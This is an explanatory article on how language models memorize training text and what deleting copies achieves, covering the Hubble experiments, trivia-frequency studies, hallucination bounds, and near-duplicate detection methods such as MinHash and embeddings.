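In snapshots taken during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while copies were still appearing in the training data, peaked after the last one and then declined. The same 256 copies could therefore be memorized strongly or hardly at all, depending on how much other text came afterwards. Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive data early in training.

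To place sensitive data early, a developer would have to know which data are sensitive before training, and some data must still come last. It is also uncertain how far the result extends to larger models, since all six models had about a billion weights, and Lesci and colleagues found that larger Pythia models kept what they had memorized for longer. If the developer shuffles the collection, the order hardly matters for text copied across the web, because some copies will come near the end.

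### What one copy can do

One copy did have a measurable effect on some tests. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, planting a question and its answer once raised average accuracy on the planted questions from PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text), and PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks).

This is consistent with the near-chance results in the table. Those models trained on five times as much text, which weakens the effect of one copy. Wei and colleagues also aimed to have more than 1,000 texts at the one-copy level, and an average over that many can reveal a shift too small to detect in any particular text. This kind of evidence shows that a model might have learned something from a particular person's page, but it can't establish whether the model did.

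The models' gains were mostly limited to the planted questions. Accuracy on unplanted questions from the same tests generally stayed flat, with small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag. Another test, WinoGrande, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. The perturbed models did worse on the twin of a planted question than on unrelated questions. They apparently linked the answer to the wording and gave the same answer for the twin, where it was wrong.

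### Recovering details from biographies

Each invented biography follows a template that gives a name, then a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a random 32-character identifier. Wei and colleagues tried to recover one detail at a time and varied how much of the biography the prompt contained. A full-prefix prompt contains everything before the missing detail, while the hardest prompt for the attacker contains only the name. The researchers either let the model continue the text freely or computed its loss on each of ten candidate answers (15 for email addresses) and counted the one with the lowest loss as its choice.

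With the most informative prompts, accuracy for the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% at just 16 copies. It was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. For the court records, where the prompt was always the preceding text, accuracy was also close to 100% at 16 copies.

The two results suggest that someone who has most of a person's record has a good chance of extracting the last line from the model, while a stranger who types only a name into a chatbot is less likely to extract details. A better prompt than those tested might extract more. A developer who checks a deletion by asking only about the name could therefore miss details that remain in the model.

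Recovery also depended on the type of detail. Given the name and nationality in the prompt, the models chose the right occupation from the candidates less than half the time, but they almost always recovered most other details if the biography had many copies. Email addresses were easy to recover with every kind of prompt. In the sample biography that Wei and colleagues print, the address is the person's first name at a common provider, so a model may be able to guess much of it from the name. Still, the model from the larger 8B training run reached 86% on heavily repeated biographies even when all the candidate addresses looked alike.

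The random identifier is a cleaner test because nothing else in the biography helps to predict it. The models could pick it from a list and write it out after a full prefix, but they never produced it from the name alone, continuing instead with a generic statement about the person. The models had evidently memorized the identifier, even though the short prompt didn't elicit it.

However, a correct answer doesn't always come from the biography. The standard models, which never trained on these biographies, often guessed nationality from the name. A birthplace is also easier to guess when the prompt includes the nationality.

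Training on a text can also help a model infer things the text doesn't state, as the chat logs show. Each log came from two crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, who chatted while playing assigned characters. Wei and colleagues added the conversation to the training data with an invented username for one worker but left out the description of that worker's character. Given that description and ten usernames, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens picked the right username 34% of the time for logs with 64 copies, compared with 10% by chance. It did little better than chance at picking the right description when given the username.

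### Biographies in different words

In the experiments described so far, every copy of a biography was identical. Wei and colleagues also trained a 1B and an 8B model on 100 billion tokens in which each copy was worded differently, so a person with 64 identical biographies in the main experiment now had 64 paraphrases. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program checked that each one contained all the original details.

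The details were still recoverable when the prompt gave the whole original biography except for one detail. With this prompt, the 8B model trained on identical copies chose the right answer 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases 89% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because the prompt used the original wording, which only the first model had trained on.

When the prompt contained only the name, the order reversed, and at high numbers of copies the 8B model trained on paraphrases chose the right detail more often than the one trained on identical text. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model remembered the content better when the wording varied, whereas identical copies led it to memorize one particular text. The advantage depended on model size and on the test. The attack failed when the 1B model trained on paraphrases had to write out the answer itself.

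Paraphrasing had a very different result for test questions. Both models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, scored no better than chance on the originals. The biographies may have been easier to learn from because their paraphrases kept names, dates and identifiers intact and varied only the sentences around them. The models were also weak at MMLU overall. The standard 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28%, where guessing gives 25%. So the result doesn't show that larger models couldn't learn an answer from paraphrases.

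The biographies are the more worrying case for deletion. A search for repeated runs of 50 tokens, like the one Lee and colleagues used, could miss most of these pages because the details they share are short. Each page would look unique, even though they all support the same facts.

### Why there is no fixed number of copies

In the Hubble models, the number of copies at which text becomes extractable depends on model size, collection size, when the copies appear in training, and the amount of text in the prompt, so no fixed threshold, such as 16 copies, applies to all cases. The choice of measure can also change the threshold by a factor of four for the same model.

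In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages was already clearly lower at four copies. A stricter test gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and required it to produce the next 100 exactly. That test showed an effect only at 16 copies. In the pairs of differently worded sentences, models began to favor the planted version at four copies.

To reproduce a passage exactly, a model must get every token right. Suppose it gets each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then reproduces 100 tokens without an error only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). At 99% per token, it succeeds 37% of the time. A model can therefore become much better at predicting a text before it can recite it, and then improve at reciting very quickly.

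*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that many studies use a 50-token prefix and require an exact match on the next 50 tokens. It also proposes a way to measure near-verbatim reproduction. An exact-match test misses a passage that differs by one comma, although a publisher would probably object to it just as much as to an exact copy. The result also depends on which text counts as a match. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, for passages with 100 copies in the training data, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% matched text anywhere in the training data.

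Tests can also suggest memorization where there is none. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. A model can do this equally well for passages that were never in its training data, so success is no evidence of memorization. Prompts with only the preceding text avoid this problem, but a model may still guess a predictable continuation. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to a GPT-Neo model and a GPT-2 model of similar size that had trained on a different collection. The GPT-Neo model completed 40% of them, while the GPT-2 model completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases.

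The number of copies of a passage depends on how much of the passage is counted. In the outputs of Comma, only 18% of copied passages had an opening that was unique in the training data, but about half were unique at full length. A passage may start with a common notice and continue with text from a single page. A developer searching the training data would then find hundreds of copies of the notice but only one of the whole passage.

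### Deleting some of the copies

The table suggests that, in the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, deleting 192 of 256 copies of a book passage would lower the score only from 1.000 to 0.996. Deleting another 48 would lower it to 0.732, and going from 16 copies to four would bring it close to chance. By this measure, a publisher with 256 copies of an article on the web would gain almost nothing from deleting the one on its own site. Counterfactual memorization of that copy would also be low, because the model would still be trained on the other 255.

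The score can't rise above 1, so it may hide some benefit at the top of the range. The results on unprompted text from Kandpal and colleagues allow another estimate. If ten copies make a sequence appear 1,000 times as often as one copy does, and the relationship has the same form throughout, the rate grows with the cube of the number of copies. Deleting one copy out of n then lowers it by

1 − ((n − 1)/n)³

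Deleting one copy would cut the rate by 0.3% if there were 1,000 copies, 3% if there were 100, 27% if there were ten, and 88% if there were two. The cube is only a rough fit to an average, but it suggests that removing one of two copies can be worthwhile. Under the earlier assumption that a single copy is enough, removing one of two would achieve nothing.

A developer who wants to stop a model from reproducing a widely copied text needs to find nearly all the copies before retraining. Kandpal and colleagues recommend deduplication even for models trained with differential privacy, because many copies can still have a large combined effect.

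In Hubble, altering the finished model did not match the results of retraining. Wei and colleagues took book passages and biographies that each had 256 copies in the training data, used half of them as a forget set and tried to preserve the rest. They tested three unlearning methods, with many settings for each, on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. None reduced memorization of the forget set to the standard model's level while leaving the other half intact. The methods weakened the model's memory of the forget set, but also of similar texts outside it.

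## Trivia questions and the number of documents that answer them

The Hubble team knew how many copies of each text they had planted, but for ordinary facts researchers have to estimate the number of supporting documents. Kandpal and colleagues, who supplied the Dante example, made these estimates for thousands of trivia questions and compared them with language models' accuracy on those questions. Their models date from 2022 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest. But they also retrained a model without the supporting documents, which is directly relevant to deletion.

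### Finding documents by the names in them

Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking, in which a program matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. They ran the program over 2.1 terabytes of training text and stored a list of the documents that mention each entity. The run took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

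For each question, they picked the entity that occurred most often among the accepted answers. They then picked the entity in the question that shared the most documents with that answer. For Dante's birthplace, these are Dante and Florence, and the count is the number of documents on both lists. They dropped questions with a count of zero, which probably came from linking errors.

Only about 60% of the documents counted this way were relevant, so the method is crude, but simpler ones do worse. Counts of documents that mention only the answer, or only the subject of the question, also rise with accuracy overall, but they had no relation to accuracy among questions with fewer than five documents that mention both.

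Later studies count differently. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) looks for single sentences that contain both names. This should produce fewer false matches, but it would miss a page that names Dante in one sentence and his birthplace in the next. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often an entity is mentioned under any name and, separately, how often it is mentioned under the name used in the question.

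### Accuracy rises with support

Each model was given four sample questions with answers before the test question. Its answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The GPT-Neo models showed the same trend. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million weights.

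The models missed questions about obscure subjects mostly because they lacked the facts, not because the questions were harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on a second set of questions, Natural Questions, which human annotators had answered with the background text in front of them. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. When the prompt included a paragraph with the answer, GPT-Neo models also did better on questions with few relevant documents than on those with many.

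A model can guess some answers, and the linking program may miss pages that state the fact without using a name it recognizes. The 25% figure therefore doesn't show that a model learns a fact from ten pages a quarter of the time.

### Retraining without the documents

A correlation between the number of relevant documents and accuracy could have another cause. Kandpal and colleagues therefore trained two models with 4.8 billion weights, one on all of C4 and the other on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions. They sorted the questions into bands by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and sampled 100 from each band. Deleting every relevant document they had found for those questions removed about 30% of C4.

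Accuracy fell most on the questions that had the most relevant documents. On questions with few relevant documents, it hardly changed.

Deleting the pages that support a fact can lower accuracy much more on well-supported facts than on rare ones, which have few pages behind them. The model trained on all of C4 already did badly on rare facts. If a model answers only 5 out of 100 such questions correctly, deleting the pages can lower its score by at most 5 points.

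The test also removed all the supporting documents that the researchers could find for each fact, which in the upper bands meant thousands per question. The large drops there show that the documents mattered together, but don't show whether any single document did.

The second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general, which weakens the comparison. Kandpal and colleagues tried to correct for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would affect those questions too. A third model, trained without a random 30% of C4, would have separated the effect of deleting those documents from the general decline. With 100 questions per band, a handful of answers can also shift a result by several points. Still, a slight general decline probably doesn't explain a drop that grows with the number of deleted documents.

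### Removing one document out of a thousand

BLOOM's results allow a rough estimate of what a smaller deletion would do. Its accuracy rose by about 30 points between 10 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. If accuracy followed this slope exactly, removing k out of n documents would lower it by

10 × log₁₀(n / (n − k)) points

| Relevant documents | Removed | Drop in accuracy |
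|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.004 points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10 points |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 points |

A drop of 0.004 points is about one more wrong answer in 23,000 questions. The estimate isn't very sensitive to errors in the counts. If only a third of the 1,000 documents state the answer, removing one that does would lower accuracy by about 0.013 points.

These are averages over many questions, and they are not causal estimates. The slope comes from comparing questions that have 100 documents with different questions that have 1,000, not from removing 900 documents for one question and retesting the model. A particular document could also matter far more than the average if, for instance, it contains the only clear statement of a fact among hundreds of passing mentions. The formula also fails when a developer removes every document that answers a question, because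 it then predicts an infinite drop.

### Documents that help without stating the fact

Even deleting every page that states a fact might not remove the fact from a model, because the model can also draw on pages that don't state it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) looked for such pages. They trained a model with eight billion weights on C4 and used a gradient-based method called TrackStar to rank all 365 million C4 passages by their estimated influence on each of 5,415 facts.

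The rankings were checked by training the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. On average, each of TrackStar's top ten passages raised this probability by 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 points for the top ten from a keyword search, even though the keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact.

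Some examples suggest why. The model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top-ranked passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing from the association between names and nationalities. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess.

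For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top-ranked passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. For rarer facts, partial matches were more common.

The check measures the effect of training a model on a passage again, which differs from the effect of never having trained on it. If the model has already learned a fact well, another statement of it adds little, even if earlier statements contributed a lot. Some rankings were also noise. For example, the top passage for Cadillac's origins in Detroit was a notice for a podcast about comics and nostalgia. In larger models and with more training, the rankings shifted toward passages that state the fact, so indirect support may matter less in models larger than this one.

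*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematics problems. It ranked a sample of five million training documents by their influence on two models from Cohere. For the model with seven billion weights, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions. For the model with 35 billion, the figure was 30%, possibly because its questions were more obscure. Many of the documents containing answers were in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese, so a search in English would miss them.

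For the mathematics problems, the corresponding figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents tended to show how to solve problems of the same type, and a document that influenced the answer to one such problem usually influenced the answers to the others. The models also relied less on any individual document than they did for facts. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, a small part of the training data, could have missed rare documents with a large effect. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps, in documents that ranked low for influence.

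If a developer removed every page that connects Alemayehu Shumye with Addis Ababa, a retrained model might still name the city, because the person's name is a clue to it. The number of documents that state a fact is therefore best read as a minimum for the number that help a model answer correctly. A house number is different because a person's name gives no clue to it.

### Facts that appear only once

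House numbers and birthdays are what Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call arbitrary facts, meaning that no rule or pattern reveals them. They proved a lower limit on how often a model will make up such facts:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration − small correction terms

A hallucination here is a plausible but false statement. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. Miscalibration is the size of the gap between the probabilities and the actual frequencies.

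Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Under a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone not yet in the collection. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never trained on. It has no information to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

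A model could remember all 200 of those birthdays perfectly and still hallucinate at this rate, because the errors concern people who were never in the collection. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many others are missing, so the limit doesn't mean that a model can't learn a fact from one document. *Innovation* (2026) therefore restates the result in terms of the probability that facts are missing from the training data.

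*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For birthdays, the correction terms subtract about 2 percentage points from the minimum error rate with 100 million training examples, and about 12 with one million. If 20% of the examples are facts that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time with the larger training set and at least 8% with the smaller one.

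These limits apply only to base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know", which avoids the error but makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage that answer, since it never earns a point and a guess might.

The theory suggests that granting a deletion request can have an unwelcome side effect. Deleting the only page with somebody's address makes the address one of the missing facts. If a model retrained without that page answers a question about the address at all, it will most likely give a wrong one.

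Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on records of films with the actors, director, genre and year. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from zero to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about zero to about 50%.

They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could cut hallucination by up to 40%, because the models became overconfident about records they had trained on. Removing duplicates makes models less likely to recite text, but it may also make them hallucinate more. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found a related drawback to training with differential privacy, which sharply raises the number of repetitions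 a fact needs.

The proof gives no reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that appear several times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles, most of which are listed in many places. They suggest that a model may still invent references because it has limited room to store real ones.

### Rare facts in newer models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used references to test 38 models. They asked each model for ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics, then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on whether the works existed, had the right details and fit the topic. They had no access to the training data, so they estimated a topic's frequency by the number of works about it in a public index. For 16 models of known size, the score roughly followed

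score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. At the steepest part of the curve, ten times as many works add about 0.11 to the score. That is close to the 10 points per tenfold increase for BLOOM, though partly by coincidence, since the two studies measured different things.

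Scores rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models. Larger models also recalled lesser-known works. The works that the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

Across all 24 topics, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model tested, had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02). Smith and colleagues attribute this to most of its answers being right. The model scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32, but comparing only these two topics makes the effect of frequency look bigger than it was for this model. Naming ten relevant works is also harder when only 32 exist.

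Training data are still very uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data for OLMo-2-13B, an open model, and found that a few, such as the United States and France, appeared far more often than the rest. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts through the training of smaller models, found that accuracy correlated more closely with the number of passages naming both the subject and the answer than with the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. Between snapshots taken during training, its billion-weight model was more likely to learn frequent facts. It was also more likely to forget them, perhaps because a model has to know a fact before it can forget it.

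It is less clear that newer models fail on rare facts because they never learned them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also usually answer four separate questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object.

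Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. When the model could work through a question before answering, recall rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with a billion weights, failed to store 85% of all the facts, while the version with 27 billion failed to store 23%.

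These results make one of Kandpal and colleagues' forecasts look too pessimistic. Extending the trend from BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, more than 500,000 times fewer. However, the tests differ, and facts on even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page appear in training data far more often than a private person's address, because other sites copy Wikipedia and developers favor it when they choose training data. Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by page views, so some of their rare facts may have appeared in many documents.

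A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it, so a wrong answer to a direct question doesn't show that the fact is gone, as with the Hubble biographies. A better check on a deletion would give the model the text just before the address on the deleted page and also let it work through the question before answering.

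## Near-duplicates and paraphrases that survive a deletion

The copies a developer has to find for a deletion are often inexact. Suppose a publisher asks for the removal of a 100-word news item. One website carries it unchanged, another includes it in a long roundup page, a third changes some words, and a fourth rewrites it entirely. If the developer deletes only the publisher's page and the unchanged copy, the other three stay in the training data. How much that matters depends on whether the publisher objects to the model reproducing the item's wording or to the model stating what the item reported.

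### Finding the copies

Exact hashing is the method that requires the least computation. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document, and identical documents get identical hashes. This finds the unchanged copy if the website added no text, not even a byline. A single different character produces a different hash, so the method misses every other version.

Shared-substring search, such as the 50-token search that Lee and colleagues used, looks for long runs of identical text anywhere in the collection. It finds the item inside the roundup page, but small changes can break up the runs. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) made sets of ten versions of a 100-token text. When they replaced four evenly spaced tokens per version, the longest run that any two versions shared averaged 41 tokens, too short for a 50-token search. Searching for shorter runs would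 catch these versions but also match stock phrases, so Wei and colleagues set a cautious threshold when they removed matching web pages from Hubble's training data.

MinHash estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FOLD*, describe the usual procedure, which starts by listing every overlapping sequence of three to five words in each document. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is

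J = (number of sequences in both) / (number of sequences in either)

Developers treat pairs above some threshold, such as 0.7 or 0.8, as near-duplicates.

The 100-word item has 96 five-word sequences, one starting at each of the first 96 words. If an editor changes ten well-spaced words, each change breaks the five sequences that contain that word, so the two versions share 96 − 50 = 46 sequences. J is therefore 46 / (96 + 96 − 46), or about 0.32. The table lists J for other edits.

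| Words changed | Original sequences left | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2, far apart | 86 | 0.81 |
| 3, far apart | 81 | 0.73 |
| 4, far apart | 76 | 0.66 |
| 10, in one block | 82 | 0.75 |
| 10, far apart | 46 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.7, MinHash would catch a copy with a new ten-word opening but miss one with four scattered corrections. A longer document can have more changes and still be caught, because the similarity depends on the share of sequences that remain unchanged.

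MinHash also misses the roundup page. If that page has 5,000 words, all 96 of the item's sequences are among the page's 4,996, so the similarity is only 0.02. One remedy is to measure the share of the item's sequences that the page contains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, which keeps test questions out of training data by removing any document that contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-token sequences. A similar rule would catch the roundup page but would still miss the edited item, because ten evenly spaced changes leave no 13-word sequence intact.

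Calculating the similarity of every pair of documents takes too long for a large collection, so MinHash uses a shortcut. It applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps the smallest value. For two documents, these smallest values agree with probability J, because any of their sequences is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the values agree only if that sequence is in both. Bore and colleagues use 112 hash functions, which give each document a signature of 112 numbers. The program divides the signature into bands and compares only documents that have a band in common. With b bands of r numbers each, the chance of comparing a given pair is

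1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 16 bands of seven, for example, a pair with a similarity of 0.7 has a 75% chance of being compared, while the edited news item has a chance of about 0.5%. Bore and colleagues needed five days to compare all the signatures for three million web pages. A standard pipeline with bands took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates.

Finding copies of one named document takes far fewer comparisons than finding all the duplicates in a collection. Comparing every pair among three million pages takes about 4.5 trillion comparisons, while checking one document against the 3.87 billion in the *Olmo 3* collection takes fewer than a thousandth as many. A developer that has stored the signatures could therefore compare them directly instead of using bands, lower the threshold and examine the candidates more closely.

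Finding the rewritten version requires a method that compares meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are and equals 1 when they are identical. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project that trains a model to check factual claims, added this comparison because MinHash missed reworded claims. It counted two claims in the training data as duplicates at a cosine similarity of 0.70 but required 0.90 for a match with a test claim, so even one project may need two definitions of a paraphrase.

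Searching by embedding produces different errors from word matching. Two journalists who report independently on the same court case may write texts with very similar embeddings, although neither copied the other. A long page that mentions somebody's address in one sentence may have an embedding that mostly reflects its main subject, so a search for the address could miss the page.

Developers seem to check their training data for test questions mostly by matching text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed these checks for leading models, and every method the developers named worked this way. The Gemini 2.5 release mentioned a check on meaning but gave no details.

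### How much an altered copy counts

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy of a text adds to a model's memory of the original wording. They had a language model write 200 texts of 100 tokens each and left half of them out of the training data. They inserted each of the other texts, along with nine altered copies of it, at random places in a public-domain book. Then they trained existing models on these 100 books for one pass and tested how well the models' predictions distinguished the inserted texts from the ones left out.

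They repeated the experiment with one to ten exact copies to put the results on a common scale. If nine altered copies helped as much as six exact copies, each altered copy would count as 6/9, or 0.67, of an exact copy. The table gives this value for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Altered copy | Weight relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
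| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Results for models from Google, Microsoft and Meta were similar, with weights of at least 0.60 for ten replaced tokens and at least 0.13 for 50.

Replacing ten tokens at random positions, as in this experiment, would give the copy a Jaccard similarity of about 0.41 with the original, measured on five-token sequences. That is well below the usual thresholds, so MinHash would probably miss these copies, even though each contributes almost two thirds as much to memorization as an exact copy.

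The paraphrases counted for less, and those that shared more wording with the original counted for more. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept the most four-token sequences and Llama's the fewest. A copy with 20 tokens replaced by random ones, which garbles the meaning, counted as much as a GPT-4o paraphrase. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared tokens. Lightly edited copies counted nearly as much as exact ones, but paraphrases counted for much less. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, an Imperial College London news article about the research, states more broadly that reworded text can count nearly as much as exact copies.

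These weights measure only memory of the wording, because the test was how well the model predicts the original text. They don't show whether a model learned the content of a paraphrase, as the Hubble models did from reworded biographies. Every set of altered copies also included the original, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of deleting it. As a rough guide, an original and nine altered copies with a weight of 0.65 each add up to the equivalent of 6.85 exact copies, and deleting the original would leave 5.85.

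### Near-duplicates in real training data

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov and colleagues searched for altered copies of passages in the Pile, a public collection used to train the Pythia and GPT-Neo models. They sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens that each had between 32 and about 1,000 exact copies. Almost 30% of the passages had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed, and 10% had more near-duplicates than exact copies. The true figures are probably higher, because the search covered only about 80% of the Pile and missed any near-duplicate that occurred only once.

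The 2026 study examined SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents. Based on a scan of 5% of the collection, the study estimated that a passage with 1,000 exact copies had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. The researchers chose passages that were already common, so an ordinary passage would have far fewer near-duplicates.

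Some of these near-duplicates are separate works with similar wording. One group consists of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a single template and differ only in the name and a few details. Training on one article helps a model reproduce the wording of another, even though they describe different places.

### Verbatim output without the verbatim text

A model can even produce a passage word for word before it has trained on that passage. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a case in the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia. Given the start of a list of medical abbreviations, the model continued with the full names of two enzymes, exactly as in a training document. That continuation occurred only once in the training data, but a snapshot of the model from before it trained on that document produced the same words.

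The enzyme names are standard, so the model had probably learned them from other medical texts. Deleting the one page with the exact sequence would not have changed this output. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the paper behind the post, examined other rare sequences that the model seemed to have memorized. In each case, either the text search had undercounted the copies or an earlier snapshot of the model could already produce the sequence.

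In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still complete passages that were deleted from its training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them.

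The surviving texts included a gardening site's entry for a plant, a family history page with a surname inserted into a template, and a standard definition of dyslexia. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of these texts and found near-duplicates of each one sampled.

A stricter deletion removed any 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed passage. Only about 1% of the passages survived, and these were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Nothing suggested that the models had composed a distinctive passage without similar text to draw on.

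Liu and colleagues got the 40% figure from passages that a model could already recite, which favors widely copied text, so the figure doesn't apply to an ordinary page. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion test on an OLMo model with about a billion weights and found that many of the memorized passages were licenses and other boilerplate. A private person's address that appears on one page, with no near-duplicates, should be much less likely to survive deletion.

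In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have been trained on and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. They then trained the models further on these versions, but not on the intact texts. Even when about half the tokens were random, a model with half a billion weights could complete one of the originals word for word. The number of copies was extreme, but the experiment shows that a model can reconstruct a text entirely from damaged versions.

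### When the wording goes but the content stays

The publisher may be satisfied if the retrained model no longer recites the news item, even if it can still report the same events from the rewritten version. But for someone who wants an address removed, the rewritten page is as bad as the original. The address is probably the same in both, so searching for it would find pages that MinHash misses, though facts without a fixed string are harder to trace.

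Near-duplicates may undermine deletion more in larger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients, or training signals, of 1,000 English documents with those of their Chinese, French and German translations. In weaker models, a document's gradient was often no more similar to its translation's than to an unrelated English page's. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its translation were clearly more similar. In such models, training on a translation may therefore partly replace training on a deleted original.

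The implications for paraphrases are less clear. Kazdan and colleagues tested translations and mechanical changes, such as dropping words or altering capital letters, but not reworded English. Similar gradients also don't show that a model trained on a translation could recite the original. In their training experiment, the researchers used exact repeats in place of texts with the same meaning, because their models, with at most 344 million weights, were too small to treat such texts as duplicates. Shilov and colleagues, whose models had between one and three billion weights, caution that larger models might depend less on shared tokens.

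Larger collections also contain more pages that resemble any given page. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents and measured how close each was to its nearest neighbor in samples of different sizes. The average similarity rose slowly up to about a million documents and much faster beyond ten million. With a fixed cosine threshold, a deletion search in a large collection would return many more pages, and someone would have to decide which are equivalent to the original.

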